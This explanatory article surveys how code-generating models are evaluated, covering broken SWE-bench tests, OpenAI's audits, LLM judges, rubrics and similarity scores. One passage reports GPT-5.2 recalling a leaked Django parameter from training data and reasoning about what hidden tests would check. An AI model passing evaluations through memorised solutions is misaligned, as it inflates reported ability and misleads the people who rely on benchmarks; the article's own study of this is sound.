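One task with a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for Pylint's class diagrams to show the types that programmers have written in their code. The developers' solution happened to include a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. A model can make the diagrams show the types correctly and still fail every test in that file, because the import fails before any test starts. A task with a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three separate issues with one function,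 but the benchmark describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks. If models couldn't solve any of those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not much above the 80.9% that models had achieved. The benchmark may therefore have caused much of the apparent slowdown.

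GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks anyway, although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. This led to the company's other reason for dropping Verified, which was that solutions had leaked into models' training data. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 knew the name from its training data, and its written reasoning mentioned that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, and found that each could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for certain tasks. Strict tests and leaked solutions are especially misleading together, because a model that remembers the original code can supply details that a model working from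 the issue alone would have to guess.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks whose descriptions also list requirements and the names that new code must use. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* presented an audit of that benchmark too.

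An automatic filter first used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task to flag 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, several agents independently investigated each task, with access to the project and the ability to run its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task, forming their own opinion before seeing the automatic analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

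Both reviews looked only at the 286 flagged tasks, so neither could find a fault in the other 445. The engineers were also more inclined than the agents to give one task several labels. Their labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, which suggests that people can agree that a task is broken more easily than they can agree on why. OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

| Fault | Who gains or loses |
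|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, which enforce details that the task doesn't state | Correct solutions fail |
| Underspecified prompts, which omit a requirement that the tests enforce | Correct solutions to the stated task fail |
| Low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |
| Misleading prompts, which point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Models that follow the instructions fail |

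The categories at the top of the table are the old narrow and wide tests under new names. Wide tests are now named for a flaw in the task description, which is fair, because the SymPy tests would have been good if the description had included all three issues.

A model can still pass some broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken ones. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, but the agents named them as the main fault in only about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. In the remaining cases, the model must have guessed what the tests required, worked it out from the surrounding code or remembered it. OpenAI's February check had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though much less than in Verified.

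OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it. It still wants to score code by running it, but it objects that open-source contributors wrote their issues and tests for people who could discuss a change at length, and that an issue and its tests often don't match when turned into a standalone task.

### Tests that compare names

A test that imports `get_annotation` is partly a similarity score, because it first checks whether the model chose the same name as the original developer, much as identifier match does. Aggarwal and Hu give an example where the test expects a particular value instead of a name. In a Django issue, a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the repaired function to return exactly `"0-0-0"`, which does not appear in the issue. A solution that returned the submitted values, as the field already does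 for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

The security tests that Wang and colleagues wrote can do the same. One of their tasks gives the model a function called `getPickleData`, an import of Python's `pickle` storage format and the instruction "Return deserialized data". The reference solution reads JSON, another format, and rejects pickled data because it can carry hidden commands. The tests require both, so a restricted reader that accepted only harmless pickled data would fail. Wang and colleagues have a good reason to leave the defence out of the prompt, since they want to see whether a model writes secure code without being told to, but the prompt could still name the expected format.

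Sometimes the agent is at fault for such failures. *FeatureArc* (2026), in which agents add features to a project in stages, reports 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests for new behaviour. In 236 of them the tests didn't compile. The agents caused all but eight of those 236 failures, mostly through mismatches such as missing names or wrong parameter types. Of the missing names, 44.1% were in the description of the current stage and another 30.5% in that of an earlier one, while about a quarter were in no description. Where a description did include the name, the agent had overlooked an instruction, and its program deserved to fail because it didn't provide what users had asked for.

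Aggarwal and Hu made the most thorough attempt to measure how often strict tests reject correct programs. They had two language models read each task's description and tests and decide whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. They counted the tests as too strict only if both models said no. On tasks that earlier reviews had labelled, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with fair tests. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. On average, the top 30 submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

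That gap could just mean that the flagged tasks are hard, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen test requirements that the task descriptions didn't specify, without showing it any agent's patch. They accepted a loosened test only if it still failed on the unrepaired project and passed on the developers' solution. Of the 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% passed the loosened tests. If all of these patches were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places.

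But loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the test was not too strict. Aggarwal and Hu therefore also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of the ones they inspected fixed the case in the issue but missed a related case that the original test had covered. The true share of unfairly rejected patches is probably well below 61%, though still large.

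### Repairing the tests

*Relic* (2026) gives a rule for hidden tests: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If the description says that a program must read JSON files, the tests may use an unseen JSON file. If the description specifies only JSON and CSV, the tests should not require YAML.

Auditors can apply this rule to existing benchmarks. When a task breaks it, they can either add the missing requirement to the description or change the tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), another coding benchmark, rewrote 22.7% of its task descriptions after a review. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which Aggarwal and Hu describe, collected 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow.

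Loosening tests can go too far. In a task about Pylint, Aggarwal and Hu's loosened test accepts any absolute path that includes the word `pylint`. A correct solution passes, but so would one that returned `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue doesn't support. Adding requirements to the description avoids this problem. It also makes the task easier, because the model no longer has to work out the detail, but that doesn't matter when the detail is arbitrary, like `"0-0-0"`.

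Benchmark builders who add tests to catch more wrong programs have to make sure the tests don't also reject more correct ones. In *BackendForge* (2026), one agent proposes new tests that the current reference program fails, and another removes any that require behaviour the visible description doesn't settle. Agents still make many mistakes at this kind of work. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked four of them to write checks from plain-language specifications. They scored 45% to 63% for faithfulness, and 12 to 20 points higher for detection. Builders can catch some unfair tests by running each new one on the reference solution, but this misses any test that the reference passes and a different correct program would fail.

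Sun and colleagues would replace tests with proofs where possible. Someone writes a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the code must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it for every input. *SWE-Proof* tries this on SWE-bench Verified and finds that carefully structured descriptions in ordinary language don't bring the same benefit. A proof removes the problem of too few inputs but not that of unstated requirements, because a specification writer can build in the original developer's arbitrary choices as easily as a test writer can.

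OpenAI's answer is to stop adapting old pull requests and have experienced developers write tasks specifically for evaluation. *E2E-SWE* (2026), which requires models to build whole programs from scratch, shows what this involves. The authors write the hidden tests first and then the specification, and compare the two one assertion at a time. Every behaviour the tests check must appear in the specification or follow from a standard convention, and the tests must exercise every behaviour in the specification. If a test depends on a choice the specification leaves open, the authors either state the choice or make the test accept any reasonable one. Language models then review the result. The one that checks fairness can't see the reference program, so it can't mistake that program's implementation choices for requirements.

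Such a specification is far more explicit than most bug reports. A model that does well with it has shown that it can build what someone has described in full. This is easier to score fairly than the everyday task of working out what the writer of a vague report wants.

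## The case for judging code without running it

Programmers often find bugs just by reading code, and some researchers want to score generated code the same way. This would avoid the need for the environment that tests run in and the single reference solution that similarity scores depend on. Tong and Zhang (2024) point out in *CodeJudge* that tests for some ordinary tasks, such as web scraping, take a lot of work to write because they require mock versions of outside systems. A good reader can also recognise a correct program that looks nothing like the reference.

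Either a conventional program or a language model can judge code without running it. The program applies fixed rules, so it gives the same answer every time but recognises only certain faults. The language model can compare the code with what the task asked for, but it makes mistakes.

### Faults that static analysis can find

Static analysis means examining a program's text without running it. In 2023, Ding, Kumar and colleagues at Amazon tried to use it to score generated code. They took 100,000 Python functions from repositories created after the CodeGen models' training data ended, and had each model write ten bodies for every function.

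A function body can't be checked alone, because it uses names defined earlier in the file. The researchers therefore checked the existing code first, then checked it again with the new body attached, and counted only the new faults against the model. In each check, Python's parser tried to build a syntax tree, and failure meant a syntax error. If the parser succeeded, a free tool, Pyflakes, searched the tree for problems such as undefined names. Neither step needs the project's libraries, and checking a million bodies took only a few hours on one processor thread.

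About 7.3% of the largest model's function bodies failed to parse, but nearly all of those had hit the 256-token length limit. Only 0.094% had any other syntax error. Many of these errors came from mixing Python versions, such as writing `print "abc"`, which Python 2 accepts and Python 3 rejects. Undefined names were more common, at 4.3%. Another 1.7% of bodies had an unused variable, which is untidy but doesn't stop a program from working.

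These error rates are a poor way to score models. The largest CodeGen model did far better than the smallest on HumanEval's tests, but its share of bodies with undefined names was barely lower, at 4.32% against 4.47%. The larger models used fewer undefined variables but more undefined functions, some of which they might have defined later in the file. The existing code also affected the rates, as one model was about eight times as likely to use an undefined name if the code above already did.

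A model could pass both static checks every time by writing only `return` in every function. Ding, Kumar and colleagues therefore also measured edit similarity, to confirm that the output was relevant. The earlier wrong answer, `return a - b`, would pass both checks too. A syntax error or an undefined variable is strong evidence that code is broken, but the absence of these errors is very weak evidence that it works.

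### How a language model reaches a verdict

Judging code more fully without running it requires knowing what the code is for. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that used LLM judges in software engineering, 26 of them from the first eight months of 2025. Of the 42 studies, 27 judged generated code. A judge can score one program at a time, choose between two, or rank several. Pass@k needs a separate verdict on each program, so only judges that score programs one at a time can replace tests directly.

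The prompt usually contains the task description, the generated code, the judging criteria and the answer format. It can include a reference solution, but many judges work without one, unlike embedding scores and the trained scorer CodeScore. A script then extracts the verdict from the model's answer.

In an early example, *ICE-Score*, Zhuo (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to rate code from 0 to 4. For correctness, 0 means that the code would fail every possible test and 4 that it would pass them all. Zhuo prompted the model to imagine those tests and "assess the logic line by line", then compared its ratings with real test results on HumanEval problems in four languages, using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of programs, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated. ICE-Score averaged 0.336 within each problem, which is still a weak match with the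 tests but better than the 0.253 for CodeBLEU, the best of the similarity scores.

Tong and Zhang suspected that asking the model for a number straight away was part of the problem. CodeJudge first has the model list what the task requires, work through the code and report anything missing. A second prompt includes this report and is used to get a verdict of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect).

CodeJudge can also give partial credit. The prompt lists eight kinds of fault at four levels of severity, and the model identifies any it finds. A formula then weights these faults by severity and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A missed edge case counts as small, a logic error as major, and an undefined name or unfinished code as fatal. A missing import counts as negligible, although the program would crash when it reached the missing library, so the graded score does not measure whether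 the code runs.

Tong and Zhang illustrate the methods with a function that sorts the letters within each word of a sentence. Here are the scores for three attempts, with no reference solution shown to the LLM judges:

| Attempt | BLEU | ICE-Score (0 to 4) | CodeJudge verdict | CodeJudge graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the letters but doesn't join them back into words | 0.779 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
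| Does nothing | 0.010 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, but written very differently from the reference | 0.231 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Only CodeJudge gets all three right, though its half mark for the first attempt is debatable because that program crashes on every input. A half mark is reasonable if the score should show how easy the program is to fix, but not if it should show how much of the program works. The example is also hand-picked. Over larger sets of programs, CodeJudge's verdicts matched the test results 80.56% of the time on average, and 73.13% when the judge had no reference solution.

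In *CODE-DITING*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small models to judge code. They first had DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before answering, judge generated programs. They kept the answers that agreed with the tests and had sound reasoning, and used 17,000 of them to train judges with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each judge answers a simple question about the code seven times, and the majority answer is its verdict.

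If each answer were independently right with probability p, the majority would be right with this probability:

P(majority right) = Σ C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(7 − k), for k from 4 to 7

Before the extra training, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 73.7% of the time. A majority vote of seven independent judgments at that rate would be right about 92% of the time. Even with the training and the voting, the model reached only 80.6%. Its votes aren't independent, because a model that overlooks a bug once will probably overlook it again.

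Yang and colleagues also tried the older prompts on the same 2,952 programs, which came from three benchmarks. These are the average accuracies in percent, with ICE-Score's scale reduced to right or wrong:

| Judge | Plain question | "Step by step" | ICE-Score | CodeJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.9 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 79.5 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

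Always giving the more common answer for each benchmark, without reading the code, would average 66.9% accuracy. GPT-3.5 barely beat that with any prompt. GPT-4o needed a prompt that helped it reason, while DeepSeek-R1 did best with the plain question, so prompts that encouraged reasoning seem to have mattered mainly for models that didn't already reason by themselves. Accuracy also depended on the task, and DeepSeek-R1 judged 92.5% of the HumanEval programs correctly but only 74.8% of those from BigCodeBench, where the code has to call functions from many libraries.

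### How judges go wrong

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, used CoderEval, a benchmark in which many functions depend on other code. They dropped tasks with unreliable tests, including 27 whose tests could be passed by a function with an empty or dummy body. Eight models wrote functions for the remaining 184 Java and 190 Python tasks, then judged their own functions, each other's and the human solutions. The judges saw the description and the code, but no reference solution to compare it with.

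The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the Java functions that passed the tests and 50% of those that failed. In Python it accepted 46% and 35%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. CodeJudge's prompt didn't help much, with kappas of 0.15 and 0.11. The results were similar for functions with no outside dependencies, so missing context can't be the main reason for the low agreement.

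Such error rates would badly distort a benchmark. Suppose a model's true pass rate is p, and the judge accepts a share s of correct programs and a share f of wrong ones. Then:

judged pass rate = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

With GPT-4-turbo's figures for judging Java, a model that solves 30% of the tasks would appear to solve 56.6%, and one that solves 60% would appear to solve 63.2%. The 30-point difference shrinks to 6.6 points, which sampling noise could easily hide.

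Pass@k is affected even more, because one wrongly accepted program is enough to count a task as solved. If a much better judge accepted only 10% of wrong programs, and its mistakes were independent, a task with ten wrong programs would still count as solved 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the judge's mistakes were correlated, that figure would be lower, but the score would still tend to rise just because the model had more attempts.

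Researchers could try to correct for this by running tests on a sample of the programs, estimating s and f, and solving the equation for p. They would need an environment for the sample, and the correction would work only if the judge made mistakes at the same rate for every model's code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to doubt that the rate is the same across models.

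The benchmark has 5,352 pairs of answers, each with one that passed and one that failed. Most pairs contain new or repaired solutions to programming-contest problems, and the rest contain test cases. A judge has to pick the correct answer, so guessing would be right half the time. Each of the 26 judges evaluated every pair twice, once in each order. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 82.12% over the three kinds of task. Models that didn't reason at length scored below 60%, including some trained specifically as judges.

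Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.85% of the easy code-generation pairs right and 62.24% of the hard ones. The gap exists partly because Jiang and colleagues counted a pair as hard if few of the top judges got it right. Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which the judge saw five samples from the same model for each problem and had to prefer a correct program to all the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 81.92% of the time for code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42.46% for its own. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell similarly, from 73.46% to 44.31%, so Gemini's mistakes were probably harder to spot, rather than Gemini favouring itself. A judge that works well on one model's code may therefore fail on a better model's.

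Choosing between two programs is also easier than scoring one. When ten of the judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of the pairs tied. But when comparing programs, some judges' accuracy changed by up to 14% depending on which answer came first. Deleting the comments from the code lowered average accuracy. Comments can help a judge follow an algorithm, but they don't affect what the program does, and a wrong program can have convincing comments.

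Crupi and colleagues tested for this kind of superficial judgement. They rewrote 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had accepted, without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo still accepted 79% of the Java functions and 64% of the Python ones. It rejected at least 88% of the versions with a deliberate bug, but it may have rejected some of these because it tends to reject altered code, whether or not the code has a bug.

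The researchers also read a sample of wrong verdicts from all eight judges. When a judge accepted bad code, it had most often missed a bug (37%), lacked knowledge of the surrounding code (32%) or worked from an ambiguous description (27%). When a judge rejected good code, the most common reason (33%) was that it had cited statements that weren't in the code or listed features as missing when they were present.

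Self-preference was a smaller problem. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own Java code slightly more than other models' code, but the effect was negligible, and the other judges showed no such bias. All of the judges seemed to underrate human code, but every human solution had passed the tests, so a judge's mistakes could only lower its rating. Much of the models' code had failed, so judges could also overrate it.

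GPT-4-turbo is now several generations old, and the reasoning models in the other two studies did much better on their tasks, so its results are weak evidence of how well a current model reads code. But the distortion in the pass rate applies to any judge, and goes away only as s approaches 1 and f approaches 0.

### Checklists for repository patches

A patch to a large project is harder to judge because it shows only the changed lines and a few around them. One approach is to have an agent explore the project first and write a rubric, a checklist of what a good patch should do. Raghavendra and colleagues introduced it in 2026 to pick the best of 16 candidate patches. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, published that November, adapts the approach to score patches and compares the scores with test results on SWE-bench Verified.

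For each task, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It then writes a rubric, usually of about ten criteria, and weights each from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). The agent can't see the developers' solution, but the number of lines changed in that solution sets the rubric's approximate length. GPT-5.4 then receives the issue, the patch being judged and the criteria without their weights, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. It has no access to the project and doesn't run any code.

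rubric score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

The rubric was fairer than the tests on the Django task with the enormous year. Its nine criteria have a total weight of 22. Nine of the submitted patches met them all and scored 1, but failed the tests because they didn't return the unexplained value `"0-0-0"`. The developers' own fix missed two criteria with a combined weight of 5, so it scored 17/22 = 0.773.

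The researchers scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems. For 400 of the 500 tasks, some patches passed the tests and others failed. When a passing patch was compared with a failing one for the same task, the rubric gave the passing patch the higher score 82.6% of the time on average, counting a tie as half. It ordered the patches perfectly on 27% of these tasks and did no better than chance on 9%. The researchers used test results to tune the instructions for writing rubrics, but the average was slightly higher, at 83.8%, on tasks they kept out of the tuning. Both models' training data could still have included the solutions, because all the tasks were public by then.

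No score clearly separated good patches from bad ones. Passing patches averaged 0.836 and failing ones 0.513, but 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch. Even the developers' solutions scored below 0.5 on 9.4% of the tasks. To get a pass rate, a researcher would have to choose a cutoff, and any cutoff would misclassify many patches.

Most impressively, ranking the 15 systems by the average score of their failed patches gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of tasks they solved, with a correlation of 0.968. Better systems apparently come closer to a correct patch even when they fail, which a pass or fail result can't show. But the strongest system's failures scored only 0.062 less than its successes, compared with a gap of 0.480 for the weakest. Some of the strongest system's failures may be good patches that unfair tests rejected,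 but the rubric is still least able to tell success from failure for that system.

The judge is also inconsistent in ways that a single average doesn't show. In another Django task, four patches consisted of the same one-line change, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. A gap that large was unusual, since judging the same patch five times against the same rubric typically changed the score by only about 0.02. Writing a new rubric changed it by about 0.11, so scores from different rubrics aren't directly comparable.

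The reference solution also influences rubric scores. Passing patches averaged 0.872 when they resembled the developers' code and 0.777 when they were written differently. Some criteria evidently describe how the developers made the change instead of what it had to achieve. In the earlier Django example, the patch that passed the tests but broke explicit sorting correctly received a low score of 0.083. But it lost most of its marks on other criteria, including some that required the developers' method and some that it arguably met.

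Having people check the criteria might help. In 2025, Shi and colleagues used a similar judge for bug fixes and found that it agreed less with human reviewers when no developer had revised its generated rubric.

### The patch that scored 0.943 and could not be imported

One SWE-bench task is to make two methods in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, accept raw bytes as well as text. A patch from one of the 15 systems made that change but also inserted a stray line, `**kwargs):`, into a different method. Python couldn't import the file, so none of the tests ran.

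The patch nevertheless scored 0.943. The judge marked every criterion about runtime behaviour as met, because those criteria concerned how the two methods handled bytes, and the patch handled them correctly. No criterion required the edited files to be valid Python. The stray line was visible in the patch, so the judge had the information it needed to notice the problem.

A syntax checker would have rejected this patch immediately. It needs no libraries or services and works on any project in the same language. Anyone who scores patches by reading them should run one first, along with a tool like Pyflakes. The checker needs the right version of the language and the complete edited file, but both are much easier to supply than a working environment.

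A syntax check would fix an embarrassing example but probably wouldn't change many other scores. Apart from unfinished code, only 0.1% to 0.2% of the function bodies that Ding, Kumar and colleagues examined had syntax errors, and those came from much weaker models.

The function that doesn't join its sorted letters would pass these checks because it parses and defines every name, yet it crashes whenever anyone calls it. A stricter checker that tracks types could detect that the code passes lists to something that expects text. For code that calls other libraries, such a checker needs information about what those libraries accept and return, often in the exact versions that the project uses, so somebody still has to install or describe part of the environment. Any type checker would also accept `return a - b` when the task asked for a sum, because subtracting two numbers is valid, so the judge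 has to compare the code with the task to catch that error.

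## Do similarity scores show whether code works?

Researchers use similarity scores to tell working programs from broken ones and to judge which of two models writes better code. The scores are bad at the first task but fairly good at the second when one model is much better than the other. People can easily mistake that success for evidence that a high score means the code works.

### Why an average can work when a single score doesn't

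Evtikhiev and Sokolov show how wrong a single score can be. Asked to join the strings in the list `['a', 'b', 'c']`, one model wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`. This code doesn't join the strings and miscopies the list, but it scores 48.09 out of 100 on BLEU.

An average over many tasks can still be informative, because even a weak tendency for working code to score higher adds up. Suppose a share p of a model's programs pass their tests, passing programs have an average similarity of m₁, and failing ones have an average of m₀. Then:

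average similarity = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) × p

If m₁ is larger than m₀, a model with more passing programs gets a higher average.

If the gap between m₁ and m₀ is a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) and scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen passing program outscores a randomly chosen failing one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Under the same assumptions, a model that passes 60% of its tasks has an expected average score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than a model that passes 30%. The better model would come out ahead about 82% of the time on 164 tasks, the size of HumanEval. On 1,000 tasks it would do so about 99% of the time, even though the score would be no better at judging any one program.

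This calculation assumes that m₀ and m₁ are the same for both models. If one model uses longer variable names or adds more comments, its average falls even when its programs work, and adding more tasks won't correct that. Averages also don't show how the scores are spread. Evtikhiev and Sokolov imagine one model whose outputs all score 50 and are about as useless as the `set` example, and another whose outputs score either 0 or 100. Both average 50, but the second model writes perfect code half the time.

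### Agreement with human ratings

The strongest-looking evidence for similarity scores comes from the paper that introduced CodeBLEU. Ren and colleagues had ten programmers rate code from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) on three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java. The correlations between each system's average rating and its CodeBLEU score were 0.977, 0.970 and 0.979 respectively, where 1 means that the two rise together in an exact straight line. For BLEU, they were 0.967, 0.940 and 0.923.

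But the first two correlations come from only four systems each, and the third from three. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.950 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with three it has to exceed 0.997. The data suggest that CodeBLEU can rank very different systems correctly, but there are too few systems to show that it does so better than BLEU. In bug fixing, plain exact match had a correlation of 0.999, higher than either CodeBLEU or BLEU.

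The bug-fixing results also show that a high similarity score is little evidence of a good fix. The weakest of the three systems scored 90.35 out of 100 on BLEU and 80.81 on CodeBLEU, but the programmers rated it 1.38 out of 5. The best scored 92.80 on BLEU and was rated 2.02. The fixes in this dataset are small, so a system can leave the bug in place and still produce something very close to the corrected function. BLEU ranked the three systems in the same order as the programmers did, but its scores above 90 would mislead anyone who took them as a sign of good fixes.

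Evtikhiev and Sokolov studied how large a difference in similarity scores has to be to show that one model is better than another. Programmers graded short Python snippets from five models on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). Each snippet received about 4.5 grades, too few to judge single snippets reliably, so the researchers compared whole models. Five models give only ten pairs, so they also made synthetic models by replacing between 1% and 30% of a model's outputs with ones that had better or worse grades. After removing duplicates, they had 81 models. For each pair, they checked whether the similarity score and the human grades led to the same conclusion about which model was better, if either.

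They concluded that a difference of less than five points out of 100 is not enough to call one model better on these snippets. On a second dataset, of Python classes that describe cards in the game Hearthstone, they put the minimum at two points.

Their detailed results are worse for BLEU than those thresholds suggest. On the short snippets, when two models' BLEU scores differed significantly and by five to ten points, the BLEU result didn't match the human grades in 12.0% of pairs, compared with 2.8% for chrF. BLEU was reliable only when the difference was above ten points. On the Hearthstone classes, BLEU results didn't match the human grades in 27.3% of pairs, even when the scores were at least four points apart. Among the real models, Codex and the best version of TranX, an older system, had almost the same BLEU scores (33.0 and 33.1), but the human grades were 59.9 for Codex and 40.1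 for TranX on a 100-point scale. Their chrF scores were further apart, at 42.8 and 32.7.

Similarity scores can also miss differences between models. On the short snippets, graders found a significant difference in 85.5% of the pairs of models whose BLEU scores did not differ significantly. That figure is partly an artefact, because the researchers had used the grades to build the synthetic models. The Codex comparison, however, involved no synthetic models.

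Codex dates from 2021, the other systems are older still, and the Hearthstone threshold is based on only two real models. This evidence doesn't justify applying the five-point rule to a current benchmark of repository code. It is still necessary to check whether a gap in similarity is large enough to matter, and the answer depends on both the score and the dataset.

### Agreement with test results

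Human graders judge whether code is useful, which is not quite the same as whether it works. Tests measure correctness more directly, although they also have faults. In the 2021 Codex paper, Chen and colleagues compared the BLEU scores of passing and failing programs for the same HumanEval problems. The two distributions overlapped, so no cutoff could separate the working programs from the broken ones.

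HumanEval problems mostly need only built-in Python, so the result might not have held for more ordinary code. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced ODEX, a set of 945 tasks based on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The tasks use 79 libraries and come with 1,707 handwritten tests. The BLEU scores of Codex's passing and failing programs barely differed. Four other similarity scores, ROUGE, METEOR, chrF and CodeBLEU, showed a similar pattern.

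Two newer scores are designed to depend less on exact wording. CrystalBLEU, from 2022, is a version of BLEU that ignores the k most frequent n-grams in a collection of code. Almost any two Python programs share sequences such as `for i in range(`, so a match on these doesn't show that the programs do the same thing. The choice of k matters. The original work used 500 and later comparisons used 50, but even 50 may leave little to compare in short programs.

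CodeBERTScore is an embedding score. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, used a neural network trained on code to turn each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, that reflects the code around it. The network also reads the task description first, so that the vectors take account of what the code is for. CodeBERTScore then finds the closest match for every token:

precision = average, over the output's tokens, of the best similarity to any reference token

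recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the best similarity to any output token

It combines the two with the same formula as chrF, using β = 1 or β = 3. It is meant to let two names match if they play the same part in the program. Zhou and colleagues describe `os.rmdir(folder)` and `shutil.rmtree(folder)` as two ways to achieve the same goal, but `os.rmdir` deletes a folder only if it is empty, whereas `shutil.rmtree` deletes the folder with everything in it. As this example shows, embeddings are good at recognising related code, but that is not enough to tell whether two pieces of code are equivalent.

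Zhou and colleagues tested these scores on Codex's solutions to HumanEval in four languages. They compared only programs written for the same problem, using Kendall's tau, the measure that Zhuo used for ICE-Score:

| Score | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.471 | 0.046 | 0.391 | 0.118 |
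| chrF | 0.532 | 0.319 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

A score with a tau of t puts a share (1 + t)/2 of the pairs in the right order. That share is 71% for CodeBERTScore in Python and 52%, almost chance, for CrystalBLEU in C++. CodeBERTScore did best on average, but its lead is small. In Python, every score's tau varied by about 0.08 to 0.10 between runs, far more than the 0.004 that separates CodeBERTScore from METEOR. Zhou and colleagues also chose CodeBERTScore's network layer separately for each language, an advantage that the older scores didn't have.

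These results are better than one might expect from the overlapping distributions, because comparing attempts at the same problem removes the differences between problems. Some reference solutions are so short and conventional that even a failed attempt resembles them, while others are so unusual that no attempt does. A researcher who wants to know whether a single program works can't make this comparison, because there is no second attempt.

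Naik (2024) measured this harder case in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, pooling the outputs of ten models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on HumanEval and MBPP. The correlation between CodeBERTScore and passing the tests was 0.16. Edit similarity, which needs no neural network, did slightly better at 0.19. A correlation of 0.16 means the score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether programs pass. Since somewhat under half of the programs passed, it also implies, by the calculation above, that the average scores of passing and failing programs differ by about a third of a standard deviation.

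Those models are at least two years old, and better models make different mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why the scores should have become more accurate. A strong model's failures are, if anything, likely to be closer to a correct solution, and so harder to recognise by comparing texts.

### LoCaL: pairs whose looks mislead

Programs that look alike often behave alike too, so it is hard to tell which kind of similarity a score reflects. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, Dristi and Dwyer (2025) introduced LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie"), a benchmark of 3,117 pairs of Python programs in which similarity in appearance does not match similarity in behaviour.

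Their example is a function that checks for palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. The original compares each letter with the one in the mirrored position and returns `False` if `text[i] != text[len(text) - 1 - i]`. Surface similarity here is the average of edit similarity and the similarity of the two syntax trees. Changing `!=` to `==` breaks the function, but its surface similarity to the original is still 0.99. A third version, `return input_str == input_str[::-1]`, does the same thing as the original but scores only 0.48.

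CodeBERTScore would be particularly poor at detecting the error in the broken version. Its final comparison keeps arithmetic operators but leaves out punctuation and most other symbols. If it also leaves out `!=` and `==`, the change can affect the score only through the vectors of nearby words.

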